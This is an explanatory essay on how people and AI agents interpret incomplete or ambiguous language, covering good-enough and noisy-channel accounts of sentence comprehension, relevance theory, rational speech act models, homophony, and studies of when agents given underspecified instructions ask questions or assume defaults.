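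Plausibility also affected accuracy. In *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*, Cutter, Paterson and Filik put accuracy across the three experiments at about 96 per cent when the doer came first, whether or not the event was likely. When the doer came second, accuracy was about 86 per cent for likely events and 72 per cent for unlikely ones. The rarity of passives doesn't explain the errors, because students had no trouble with sentences like "It was the man who bit the dog", which are even rarer but put the doer first.

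Ferreira concluded that people use two heuristics, one based on word order and a weaker one based on what usually happens in the world. A slower grammatical analysis runs alongside them and usually corrects their mistakes. The correction fails more often when both heuristics give the same wrong answer, as they do for "The dog was bitten by the man."

In *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010) repeated the test with 72 people, using yes-or-no questions such as "Catcher = fish?" The table shows how often the participants answered correctly.

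| Sentence | Questions about the doer | Questions about the one acted on |
|---|---|---|
| The angler caught the fish | 99.5% | 78% |
| The fish caught the angler | 91% | 77% |
| The fish was caught by the angler | 90% | 83% |
| The angler was caught by the fish | 74% | 75% |

Answers to the doer questions reproduce Ferreira's pattern, but neither word order nor plausibility reliably affected answers to the questions about who or what was acted on. This is a problem for the first-noun rule, since anyone who takes the angler for the catcher should also take the fish for the one caught. The wording of these questions ("Catchee = angler?") may partly explain the result. It was probably confusing, since people got more than a fifth of them wrong even after the simplest sentence.

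The doer-first heuristic has a good record. In *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, Bader and Meng (2025) counted how often four arrangements of the doer and the object of an action occurred in a collection of German text. The doer came first in about 84 per cent of those sentences, even though German also allows the object to come first. Ferreira and Patson compare good-enough comprehension to Gigerenzer's fast and frugal heuristics.

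### Allowing for garbled words

The good-enough account treats misreadings as a side effect of saving effort. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, suggest that many of them are sensible guesses. Speakers make slips, background noise hides words, and readers skip over them. To work out what a speaker meant, a hearer should therefore allow for the chance that the words they received contain errors. Ferreira and Patson give the example "I left the briefcase in my cigar", a real type of slip that a listener would be foolish to take literally. In MIT's *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life*, Leon Bergen describes people as "proofreading" what they hear.

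Engineers call a connection that can corrupt a message a noisy channel, and the theory takes its name from them. It applies Bayes' rule to the sentence the speaker intended:

P(intended | heard) is proportional to P(intended) × P(heard | intended)

The first factor is how likely a speaker is to want to express such a meaning in that form. The second is how likely the intended sentence was to reach the hearer as the words they heard.

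Suppose a manager writes, "Give the new printer the intern." Read literally, this assigns the intern to the printer, which is odd but possible. The more usual request would be "Give the new printer to the intern", and the manager may have left out "to". Say the literal request has a prior probability of 0.01, the ordinary one has 0.99, and the chance of losing "to" is 0.005. A sentence nearly always arrives intact, so the literal reading scores about 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, while the ordinary one scores 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495. The probability that the manager meant the ordinary request is 0.00495 ÷ 0.01495, or about one in three.

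An assistant that always chose the more likely reading would keep the literal one here, but small changes in the numbers matter a lot.

| Change to the example | Probability that the manager meant the ordinary request |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| The manager drops words four times as often | 66% |
| Odd requests are ten times as common | 4% |
| Two independent slips are needed, not one | 0.2% |

Gibson and colleagues tested four predictions of this kind, and all four held. Hearers should move towards a plausible meaning more readily when its wording is close to what they heard and when they have recently met many errors, but less readily when people around them often express strange ideas. They should also suspect a missing word more than an extra one. A lost word can only be one of the few in the sentence, while an added word could be any in the language, so each particular addition is less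 likely.

When people were given the sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which makes sense if "to" is added, they answered about half the questions about who received what according to its literal meaning. When a sentence would make sense with "to" removed, they followed the literal meaning about 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent for sentences that already made sense.

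### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts predict that people will favour plausible meanings, so that finding alone can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ for passives. Making "The girl was kicked by the ball" sensible requires removing two words or swapping the nouns, so the noisy-channel account predicts that hearers will seldom do it, while the first-noun rule predicts frequent mistakes. When Gibson and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions such as "Did the girl kick something?", people misread passives only 2 to 4 percentage points more often than actives.

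Guesses about garbled words cannot explain the errors listeners make on plausible passives, however. A listener who hears "The man was bitten by the dog" has no reason to suspect a slip, since reversing the roles makes the event less likely. Yet accuracy on such sentences in Ferreira's experiments was about 10 points lower than on actives. The first-noun rule or trouble remembering the sentence may have caused those errors.

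Bader and Meng found a sharper test in German, where the word for "the" is "der" before a masculine subject and "den" before a masculine object. "Den Gärtner hat der Salat gegossen" means that the lettuce watered the gardener, although the gardener comes first. Swapping "der" and "den" gives a sensible sentence with the usual word order. A passive with the same meaning also mentions the gardener first, but no such easy swap makes it sensible. The first-noun rule therefore predicts errors on both kinds of sentence, while the noisy-channel account predicts them mainly on the active one.

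The results matched the noisy-channel prediction. People answered about 73 per cent of questions correctly after implausible object-first sentences, compared with 99 per cent after ordinary sensible ones. Implausible passives, like implausible sentences in the usual order, produced few errors. Errors were also more common when the experiment contained fewer implausible sentences. But when Bader and Meng asked people to correct implausible sentences, people often swapped the nouns, a correction they seemed not to consider when answering questions. Bader and Meng suggest that people who know they're looking for errors give the literal meaning a lower prior probability.

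On the noisy-channel account, an ideal hearer would also know which errors speakers tend to make. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, asked people to correct faulty sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer may have meant "gifts", which differs from "gift" by one letter, or "is", which looks nothing like "are". People's corrections depended partly on how likely each meaning was. In a sentence about a rug under some chairs, for example, one rug is much likelier than several, so the verb is almost certainly the error. After allowing for meaning, the corrections implied that wrong verbs are more common than wrong nouns, which matches studies of speech. A preference for the smallest change would not explain this, because it would favour changing "gift" to "gifts".

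These participants knew that every sentence contained a mistake, so the experiment measures how well people correct errors, not how often they look for them. The results are still hard to explain with a rule as crude as "the first noun is the doer".

Some sentences seem fine until a reader tries to say what they mean. "More students have been to Russia than I have" compares a number of students with nothing. In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) had nearly 500 people rate such sentences. The researchers estimated how likely each sensible alternative was and how easily it could turn into the faulty sentence. These estimates helped to predict the ratings, and also explained why the illusion of sense is stronger with "than I have" than with "than the teacher has".

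Dario Paape had used the same illusion in 2024 to test the two accounts against each other. He assumed that people must notice an error to correct it, as the noisy-channel account proposes, but can miss it in good-enough processing. Most participants said they understood the sentence, and only some of them also marked it as incorrect, so he concluded that both processes contribute. Zhang and colleagues reply that the noisy-channel theory describes which meaning a hearer should arrive at, but not how the hearer gets there or whether they are aware of the process. The hearer could be using a good-enough heuristic.

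This reply makes the two accounts compatible, much as Parpart and colleagues showed mathematically that take-the-best is a special case of a Bayesian model. It also makes the noisy-channel theory harder to refute, because evidence about what people notice no longer counts against it. The theory still makes risky predictions about which sentences people will misread, and the German experiments show that it can predict this better than the first-noun rule.

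### Mistakes in reading or in answering

All of this evidence comes from people answering questions about sentences, rating them or correcting them. They may have understood a sentence correctly and then made a mistake when recalling it. Someone asked to name the doer has to search their memory of the sentence, and may pick the one that came first or the one that usually bites.

In 2018 Markus Bader and Michael Meng had people judge quickly whether sentences were plausible. Anyone who misread "The dog was bitten by the man" as "The dog bit the man" should have called it plausible, but people judged implausible passives very accurately. Paolazzi and colleagues measured reading times and accuracy in four experiments. People read passives faster than actives in all four, although the good-enough account predicts a delay while the grammatical analysis corrects the heuristic. Readers who skipped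 the correction might also be fast, but in the first experiment people answered just as accurately after passives as after actives. Later experiments found more errors after passives on questions about who did what, and in the fourth, this difference in accuracy was related to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Paolazzi and colleagues conclude that passives are easy to understand but hard to remember.

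Cutter and colleagues used reading speed to test comprehension, without asking questions about the important sentences. Their 120 participants read "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", or an equivalent sentence with the peasant first. In the next sentence, either the peasant rode back to the countryside or the king rode back to his castle. Readers should slow down if they believe the person riding is dead.

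After sentences that put the doer first, people spent 110 milliseconds longer on the end of the follow-up about the king than on the end of the one about the peasant. If they had reversed the roles in 28 per cent of the passives, as Ferreira's figures suggest, the gap after passives should have been roughly half that, but it was 128 milliseconds. The experiment is good evidence against frequent misreading, but it could not have detected the rate of a few per cent that Gibson and colleagues found.

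Cutter and colleagues think it unlikely that people read more carefully because they knew another sentence was coming. Ferreira's students knew in advance that they would have to name the doer or the one acted on in a third of all trials, which should have made them at least as careful.

Garden-path sentences provide better evidence for the good-enough account. A question such as "Did Mary bathe the baby?" might itself revive the wrong reading, so Nikole Patson and colleagues asked people to recall the sentences instead. Most still reported that Mary had bathed the baby. In a 2013 eye-tracking study by Timothy Slattery and colleagues, readers reacted to later words as if they had worked out the correct structure. The wrong reading seems to arise as people read the sentence and then to stay in memory after they have found the correct structure.

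Similarly, words that a speaker corrects can still affect how listeners interpret a sentence. After "I want you to put, uh, drop the ball", listeners were more likely to call the sentence ungrammatical than when they heard it without the slip. "Put" requires a location, and listeners apparently still expected one after the speaker had replaced the word with "drop". Reading times also show that people briefly consider structures that the grammar of the sentence rules out. Whitney Tabor and colleagues found that readers slow down at "tossed" in "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee by the opposing team", apparently because "the player tossed a frisbee" makes sense by itself.

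The most direct reply about passives comes from the experiment with the angler. After each question, participants described an unrelated picture. People tend to reuse a structure they have just heard, and participants did use more passives after plausible passives than after plausible actives. After implausible sentences the pattern reversed, as if participants had mentally rearranged the sentences to make sense of them. However, the experimenters acknowledge that the question could have prompted the rearrangement. Passives also made up only a few per cent of the descriptions in every condition.

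The objection therefore holds for most passives but not for garden-path sentences. An assistant may understand an instruction correctly but mix up who was to do what by the time they act on it an hour later. Rereading the message before acting would prevent that mistake, but reading it more carefully the first time would not.

### Language models doing sums while they read

If people fall back on plausibility to save effort, they should rely on it more when they're doing another task at the same time. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They alternated the words of sentences with parts of sums, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and followed each sentence with a question such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" Some sentences were plausible, and others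 were implausible, such as one in which the cocktail blended the bartender.

Each model read the sentences without sums, with sums to ignore, and with sums to solve. The last two conditions contain the same sums, so a difference between them should reflect the work of solving them. The sums ranged from two one-digit numbers to three thirty-digit ones. Emura and Sugawara discarded any trial in which the model got a sum wrong, so a model couldn't do well by skipping the arithmetic.

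Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, relied more on plausibility when they had to solve the sums. For four of six sentence types, they were less accurate on implausible sentences in this condition than in the others, although o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did not show this effect. They generally became less accurate when sums were added to the text, and having to solve them made no clear further difference, so the jumbled text was probably the main problem.

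The three affected models made most of their mistakes on sentences that look sensible without their small grammatical words, such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which reduces to chef, send, friend, gift. GPT-4o also had trouble with passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", where the remaining words put the bartender first, as the first-noun rule requires. Errors were most common with thirty-digit sums. The models also tended to answer "yes", but this explains only some of the errors, because the effect also appeared when "yes" was the correct answer.

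Emura and Sugawara gave people a version with one-digit sums. They recruited 33 people and kept 14 after applying the same kinds of accuracy checks they used for the models.

| Condition | Plausible sentences | Implausible sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sums | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.025 |
| Sums to ignore | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.035 |
| Sums to solve | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.064 |

(The gaps come from unrounded accuracies.) The gap widened by about 4 percentage points under load, as the theory predicts, but accuracy on plausible sentences fell by 13 points, so load mostly lowered accuracy overall. Emura and Sugawara ran no statistical tests because they had so few participants, and the difference could be due to chance.

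They also don't test whether the good-enough or the noisy-channel account is correct, and the results would fit either. A busy reader may skip the grammatical analysis, or may correctly allow for the chance of having missed a word. In the printer example, a reader who is four times as likely to miss a word should raise the probability of the ordinary request from 33 to 66 per cent.

It is less clear what "busy" means for a language model, and Emura and Sugawara can't explain why GPT-4o showed the effect and GPT-4.1 did not. They caution that different prompts might change the results. All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the findings may not apply to current models.

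## How speakers rely on hearers to fill in the rest

Speaking and writing are the slow part of communication, so people say little and expect their hearers to work out the rest. In the linguist Stephen Levinson's phrase, "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". The manager who wrote "Send the report to the team" could have written "Send the final version of the accident report, as an attachment, to all five members of the warehouse team before three o'clock." That message has 22 words instead of six and would take 24 seconds longer to type at 40 words a minute. If the assistant was at the same meeting and knows who is on the team, they would already know most of what the extra words add.

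### Stopping at the first reading that is relevant enough

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how hearers fill in what speakers leave out by treating conversation as a cooperative activity. On his account, as summarised in *Inferential Pragmatics and Epistemic Vigilance* (Mazzarella, 2015), hearers expect speakers to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and they look for a meaning that fits those expectations. "You are the cream in my coffee" is obviously false, so the hearer looks for a related thought that the speaker could sincerely hold. Hearers also expect speakers to give as much information as the conversation needs, without redundancy, according to *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016). If a manager tells an assistant that some of the figures are wrong, the assistant infers that others are right, because a manager who thought they were all wrong would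 have said so.

Grice showed how a hearer could justify such a conclusion, but he didn't claim that people go through those steps each time. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson introduced relevance theory in 1986 to describe what hearers actually do. In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) say that a remark's relevance increases with the worthwhile conclusions a hearer can draw from it and decreases with the effort of drawing them. They give the example of Mary, who dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken and asks her host what is for dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat", because she can draw more conclusions from it. It is also more relevant than "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46", which leads to the same conclusions but makes her do a sum first.

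With every remark, a speaker asks for the hearer's attention and so implies that the remark will be worth the effort of understanding it. The hearer can therefore try interpretations in the order they come to mind, and stop at the first that is as relevant as expected. Hearers use this procedure to work out which person a name refers to, which sense of a word applies, and what the speaker is hinting at.

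The procedure is a form of satisficing, but the hearer has an advantage over Simon's house seller, whose buyers arrive in no helpful order. A speaker who wants to be understood chooses words that will bring the intended meaning to mind before any other acceptable one. A considerate speaker also avoids remarks with two satisfactory readings, because the hearer would have to do extra work to choose between them. The ease with which a reading comes to mind is therefore some evidence that it is the right one.

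Wilson and Sperber don't put numbers on effort or benefit. They argue that people compare the two intuitively and that some aspects, such as the strength of a hint, may not be measurable. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a researcher often can't predict which reading a hearer will stop at.

### When the speaker is careless or deceptive

The first acceptable reading is the right one only if the speaker knows what will come to the hearer's mind. An assistant who has spent all morning on the sales report may think of it first when the manager mentions "the report". If the manager didn't know how the assistant had spent the morning, the fact that the sales report came to mind first is not evidence that she meant it.

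Mazzarella, in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* (2015), discusses a similar case, adapted from one of Sperber's. Carol and John are at a party, and their babysitter leaves at midnight. At half past eleven Carol says, "It's late." John is worried about a delivery due that day, so he first takes her to mean that the delivery is late. This reading is relevant to him, but Carol doesn't know about the delivery and can't have meant it.

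In Sperber's own version, Carol has arranged for the babysitter to stay until one, and doesn't realise John knows this. She is bored and says "It's late" to make him think they have to leave. If John trusts her, he will reject the correct interpretation, because he assumes she wouldn't imply something she knows to be false. He may decide instead she is thinking of the last train. To understand her, he has to recognise that she is trying to deceive him.

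Sperber described three versions of the procedure in 1994, which differ in how much the hearer takes for granted.

| Strategy | What the hearer assumes about the speaker | The hearer stops at the first reading that |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve optimism | Well informed and honest | is relevant enough to the hearer |
| Cautious optimism | Honest, but perhaps badly informed | the speaker might have thought would be relevant enough |
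| Sophisticated understanding | Perhaps neither | the speaker might have thought would seem relevant enough |

Cautious optimism is enough to understand Carol in the delivery case, but only sophisticated understanding works when she is lying.

Sperber and colleagues later used the term epistemic vigilance for people's checks on a speaker's competence and honesty, and on whether a claim fits what they already know. They thought a hearer first works out what the speaker means and then uses these checks to decide whether to accept it. Mazzarella argues that the checks also affect which meaning the hearer arrives at. When John thinks of the delivery, he checks whether Carol knows about it, and based on the answer he moves on to the next reading. On this view, a single procedure combined with these checks produces all three patterns, so people don't need three separate strategies.

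Children start making such checks early. Sixteen-month-olds tend to look surprised when someone who can see a familiar object calls it by the wrong name, and two-year-olds trust speakers more if they have been accurate before. Between the ages of four and six, children learn to cope with deliberate deception. These findings show that people assess speakers, but Mazzarella's claim about when they do so rests mainly on examples like Carol's.

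Hearers also take shortcuts when they check what they are told. According to Sperber and colleagues, they test a claim only against the beliefs that came to mind while they were interpreting it. An assistant who doesn't think of the contractors on the team won't notice that the manager has forgotten them.

### Why an efficient language is ambiguous

Hearers also have to work out which meaning of a word is intended, since most common words have several. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that any efficient language will be ambiguous, provided that context gives some information about what people mean. The linguist Noam Chomsky, by contrast, has cited ambiguity as a reason to doubt that language is well designed for communication.

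Their first argument measures a hearer's uncertainty by its entropy, in bits:

H[M] = −Σ over m of P(m) × log₂ P(m)

where P(m) is the probability that the speaker means m. Suppose "the report" means the sales report half the time and the accident report the other half. A hearer who knows nothing else needs one bit of information to tell which. Now suppose that half of all requests follow a safety meeting, that 90 per cent of those are for the accident report, and that 90 per cent of the rest are for the sales report. A hearer who knows whether there has been a meeting needs only 0.47 bits on average. A message that supplied the whole bit would spend 0.53 bits repeating what the hearer could already tell. An efficient language leaves that part out, so its words look ambiguous to anyone who sees them without the context.

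The second argument is that reusing easy words saves effort. Some words are easier to say and recognise than others, usually because they are short and common. If two meanings rarely turn up in the same situation, as with a run in baseball and a run in a pair of tights, people can use an easy word for both, rather than a harder word for the second. Pilots, by contrast, use the longer word "Bravo" for B because a noisy radio makes the short one hard to recognise.

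Both arguments assume that speaker and hearer share context and that hearers can use it with little effort. A colleague who receives the manager's message without knowing about the meeting lacks the information that made it clear. Piantadosi and colleagues think such confusion is rare enough to ignore as an approximation, though they acknowledge that one group of researchers who collected real examples could not estimate how often it happens.

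The second argument predicts that easier words will have more meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues tested this on dictionaries of English, German and Dutch. In all three languages, shorter and more frequent words had more homophones (unrelated words that sound the same). Words made of common sound sequences had more homophones in German and Dutch, but not in English. English nouns, verbs and adjectives also had more senses if they were short, frequent and made of common sounds. The results for syllables were mostly similar, although in German the effect of length was the opposite of what the argument predicts.

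Chance could produce the same pattern, because there are fewer possible short words than long ones. A language with 100 syllables has 100 possible one-syllable words and 10,000 two-syllable ones. If each of 50 meanings had a randomly chosen one-syllable word, about 12 pairs of meanings would share a word on average. With two-syllable words, the average would be about 0.12 pairs.

Trott and Bergen (2020), in *Why do human languages have homophones?*, tested the idea that languages prefer to reuse easy words by generating artificial vocabularies for five languages. Each had as many words of each length as the real language and similar sound patterns, but the procedure did not favour reusing words. The most ambiguous word in the real English vocabulary had 7 homophones, compared with an average of about 20 in the artificial versions. In Dutch the figures were 5 and 97. Short words also attracted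 homophones more strongly in the artificial vocabularies than in the real ones. A preference for reusing easy words is therefore not needed to explain the pattern, and languages may even avoid giving one word too many meanings. The results were less clear for the share of words with at least one homophone, which was higher in real English, French and Japanese than in the artificial versions.

The result depends on how well the artificial words imitate real ones. Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *On Homophony and Rényi Entropy*, found that the kind of model Trott and Bergen used had overfitted, producing certain words far too often and exaggerating the number of homophones. By their figures, two randomly chosen words would sound alike about 2.2 times as often in that model's English as in the real vocabulary. With a neural network that predicted unseen words better, the ratio was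 only 1.2. But in Dutch, real words sounded alike about one and a half times as often as the network's, and in German there was no clear difference. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pressure for or against homophones.

In *Languages are efficient, but for whom?*, a later study of six languages, Trott and Bergen (2022) found that frequent words have fewer homophones than their sounds would predict, which spares hearers some work. They got the same result with a neural network, so it doesn't depend on the older model. The argument from entropy still holds, because it is mathematical, but it shows only that ambiguity can be efficient. The evidence from vocabularies no longer gives much reason to think that efficiency is why homophones exist.

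Speakers' behaviour is better evidence that they rely on hearers. Victor Ferreira and colleagues found in 2005 that people who could see two baseball bats would say "the small bat" to avoid ambiguity. They avoided ambiguity much less often when the other bat was an animal. They may not have noticed that the word had two meanings, or they may have trusted the hearer to work out which one they meant. *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020) reports that the words around an ambiguous word tend to be more informative, so speakers compensate to some extent.

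### Reasoning about what the speaker could have said

Hearers can also learn from the words a speaker didn't choose. The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this idea into a calculation. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank describe extensions that cover exaggeration, irony and metaphor.

In the example that *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* uses, a speaker has drawn one of three objects from an urn: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The speaker may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and says "blue". The model has three parts:

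L₀(o | u) ∝ P(o) if the word u is true of the object o, and 0 if it isn't

S₁(u | o) ∝ L₀(o | u)^α

L₁(o | u) ∝ P(o) × S₁(u | o)

L₀ is a literal hearer, who considers only whether the word is true. S₁ is a speaker who prefers words that would lead the literal hearer to the right object. L₁ is a hearer who applies Bayes' rule to that speaker's choice of words. The rationality parameter α controls how strongly the speaker prefers the better word. Here α is 1, and all three objects are equally likely.

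On hearing "blue", the literal hearer gives each blue object a probability of 0.50. A speaker who means the blue square could say "blue" or "square". Either word gives the literal hearer an even chance of being right, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. A speaker who means the blue circle could say "blue" or "circle". "Circle" identifies the object for certain, which is twice the literal hearer's chance of being right with "blue", so this speaker says "blue" only a third of the time. A hearer who takes this into account gives the blue square a probability of ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓) = 0.60.

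A speaker can then anticipate this more thoughtful hearer, a hearer can anticipate that speaker, and so on. In the second round, a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" only two times in seven, which raises the probability that "blue" refers to the blue square to 0.64.

| Rounds of reasoning | Probability of the blue square | Gain from the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
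| 2 | 0.636 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.652 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.660 | 0.007 |

The probability never exceeds two-thirds, however many rounds the hearer completes, yet every round takes as much work as the first. In each round, the hearer considers each of the four words for each of the three objects, once from the speaker's side and once from the hearer's, which makes 24 entries. That is easy here, but a message with many ambiguities has far more readings to consider in every round.

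The hearer has a stronger reason to stop early than the shrinking gains alone. If a wrong choice loses 10 units, the first round is worth 1 unit, because it raises the hearer's chance of picking the right object from 50 to 60 per cent. The second round raises the hearer's confidence to 64 per cent, but this is worth nothing to a hearer who only has to pick an object, since the blue square was already the best choice. It could matter if the hearer can also ask the speaker and would do so unless at least 62 per cent sure. Even then, 64 per cent is correct only if the speaker thinks that far ahead. If the speaker considers only a literal hearer, 60 per cent is correct and the second round makes the hearer overconfident.

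One round of reasoning about the speaker isn't always enough. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle, a red square and a grey circle, and the speaker may say "blue", "red", "square" or "circle", but not "grey". After hearing "blue", a hearer who reasons for one round finds the two blue objects equally likely. A second round raises the probability of the blue circle to 57 per cent. A speaker who means the grey circle has to say "circle", so that word is a poor way to pick out the blue circle. "Square" is a better way to pick out the blue square, because a speaker who means the red square would usually say "red". A speaker who says "blue" is therefore more likely to mean the blue circle.

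### How deeply people reason

Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking 206 people to bet on which word a speaker would use and 263 to bet on which object a speaker meant (Goodman, 2018). Another 276 bet on the object after being told that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, which measured how likely people thought a speaker was to refer to each object. When the researchers combined these last bets with the model's predictions of speakers' word choices, the result closely matched the second group's average bets (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match).

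Hearers who reason very differently can produce the same average, though. If 80 per cent of hearers guessed between the two blue objects and 20 per cent always chose the square, the square would get 60 per cent of the choices, the same share as if everybody had reasoned for one round. Franke (2015) compared the two possibilities using games that each person played repeatedly, and found that a model in which everyone reasons alike predicted individuals' choices very poorly. Franke and Degen found that hearers fell into groups that matched three depths of reasoning.

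It isn't clear why some people stop sooner than others. In Mayn's doctoral dissertation, people who were better at logical reasoning, or at working out what others are thinking, did better in these games, but working memory made no difference. So hearers who settle for the literal meaning probably don't do so simply because they lack the memory to hold the alternatives in mind.

Hearers also adjust to the speaker. Mayn and colleagues found in 2025 that people were more likely to take an ambiguous message literally when they thought it came from a child than from an adult. The model supports this choice, because a speaker who picks any true word at random would say "blue" equally often for the blue square and the blue circle, so the literal hearer's 0.50 is correct. Likewise, a human or AI assistant should hesitate to read much into "the report" if the manager wrote in a hurry, because she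 may never have considered writing "the accident report".

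## Acting on incomplete instructions: asking or assuming

An assistant can act on a message without understanding every part of it. McShane and Nirenburg, in *Decision-Making During Language Understanding by Intelligent Agents*, call an interpretation actionable if the agent judges it sufficient for the reasoning and action that come next. The interpretation may leave parts of the message unanalysed, or the agent may need someone's help to reach it. The agent satisfices by estimating, after each stage of analysis, whether it has understood enough for the next action, and stopping if it has.

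McShane and Nirenburg give the example of a program that plays a patient so that medical trainees can practise. The program looks for a question or recommendation to respond to in what the trainee says, and can ignore the rest. It also reuses stored meanings for common phrases such as "How are you feeling?" McShane and Nirenburg think real patients also listen selectively, for instance when a doctor lists every possible side effect of a medicine.

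McShane and Nirenburg's design assigns a confidence level to each decision, such as which sense a word has or whom "he" refers to, and combines these levels into an overall figure. If that figure is above a threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise it can simplify the sentence and try again, wait for the speaker to say more, or ask a question. The overall figure can be low even when confidence in each decision is high. If an interpretation depends on five independent decisions, each 95 per cent likely to be right, the full interpretation is right only 77 per cent of the time. McShane and Nirenburg had built only parts of the design, so they couldn't test how often it would stop at the right point.

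An interpretation can be actionable for one step and not for the next. If a manager writes "Send the report to the team", an assistant may know which report she means but not which team. The assistant can then check the file for errors but shouldn't send it. The criterion also relies on the agent's own judgment, so an assistant who is confident about the wrong team will treat that interpretation as actionable.

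### What a question costs

An underspecified instruction lacks information that the agent needs to carry it out as intended. People leave out details because they expect others to fill them in, and an agent that can't do this reliably has to either assume a default or ask.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, lists three drawbacks of asking: a question interrupts somebody, it delays the work until the reply arrives, and too many questions erode the user's trust. These drawbacks are small in a chat, where the user is already reading, but larger when an AI agent is working through dozens or hundreds of steps while the user does something else.

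Wrong assumptions also do more damage in long tasks, because later steps build on them. Some of the damage is only wasted work, as when an assistant has to redo a report in another format, but some is permanent, as when it emails medical details to outside contractors. Like any further analysis, a question is worthwhile if the improvement it is likely to bring outweighs the time and effort it takes.

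The agent can often postpone the choice between asking and assuming without losing anything. It can do the steps that don't depend on the missing fact, and ask before the first step that does. The assistant could attach the report and write the email before asking which team should get it.

### Removing information on purpose

Pu and colleagues removed pieces from complete instructions to measure how much missing information matters. They distinguish four kinds of missing information, and one of their examples is the manager's request.

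| Missing information | Example | What the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary." | What to summarise, for whom and at what length |
| Constraint | "Book a reasonable flight." | The budget |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where to find it |
| Context | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, and whether to use email or chat |

They started with tasks that AI agents could already do reasonably well, so that later failures would come mainly from the missing information. A language model picked out the pieces of information in each instruction and gave each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. One score was for how much harm a wrong value would do, and the other for how easily an agent could guess the right value. The priority for removal was

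priority = harm × (1 − ease of guessing)

For example, if a task fails unless the agent saves its work under a particular file name, and the agent has no clues to that name, the priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If the agent needs a particular input file but might find it by listing the folder's contents, the priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The researchers then ran agents several times on each altered task and classified the task by the results. A task was outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and benign if the agent reliably filled the gap and succeeded. They discarded alterations that had only created a different task, such as shortening "Find all users between 18 and 34" to "Find all users", which an agent can carry out without asking anything.

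This left 285 tasks from three benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of faults in real computer programs. Agents attempted each task three times and passed if they succeeded at least once. In one condition, they could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the full instructions and answered only questions about the missing parts. The table shows the average pass rates across models.

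| Benchmark | Full instructions | Information removed | Removed, but the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Being able to ask helped agents most when the gap in their instructions was serious. On MCP-Atlas, it raised the average pass rate from about 10 to 63 per cent for outcome-critical tasks and from 65 to 73 per cent for divergent ones, while the rate for benign tasks stayed at 94 per cent. The 10 per cent partly reflects task selection, since the researchers counted a task as outcome-critical only if agents had failed it. The rise to 63 per cent is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it.

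GPT-5.2 asked questions more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both benchmarks, but gained more than Sonnet on only one. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of attempts and Sonnet in 73 per cent. Both gained 32 percentage points, though Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of attempts and rose from 69 to 91 per cent, while Sonnet asked in only 11 per cent and gained nothing.

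Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent responds to how much its questions burden the user. Sonnet adjusted sensibly, but only after the researchers described the user's situation. When told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions, and its score rose by 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions therefore added 8.9 points, less than half the gain per question that the 124 produced.

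This study tested five models that are no longer current (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), so the rates may not hold for their successors.

### Vague wording

Deleting a detail from an instruction may do less harm than making it vague. In one task, the original instruction was to make the top cells of a spreadsheet sky blue, and it included the exact colour code. One altered version left only the instruction to change the background colour, while another specified "a specific shade of blue". Across 233 altered tasks from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6 per cent when the researchers deleted details, but 19.2 per cent when they made them vague.

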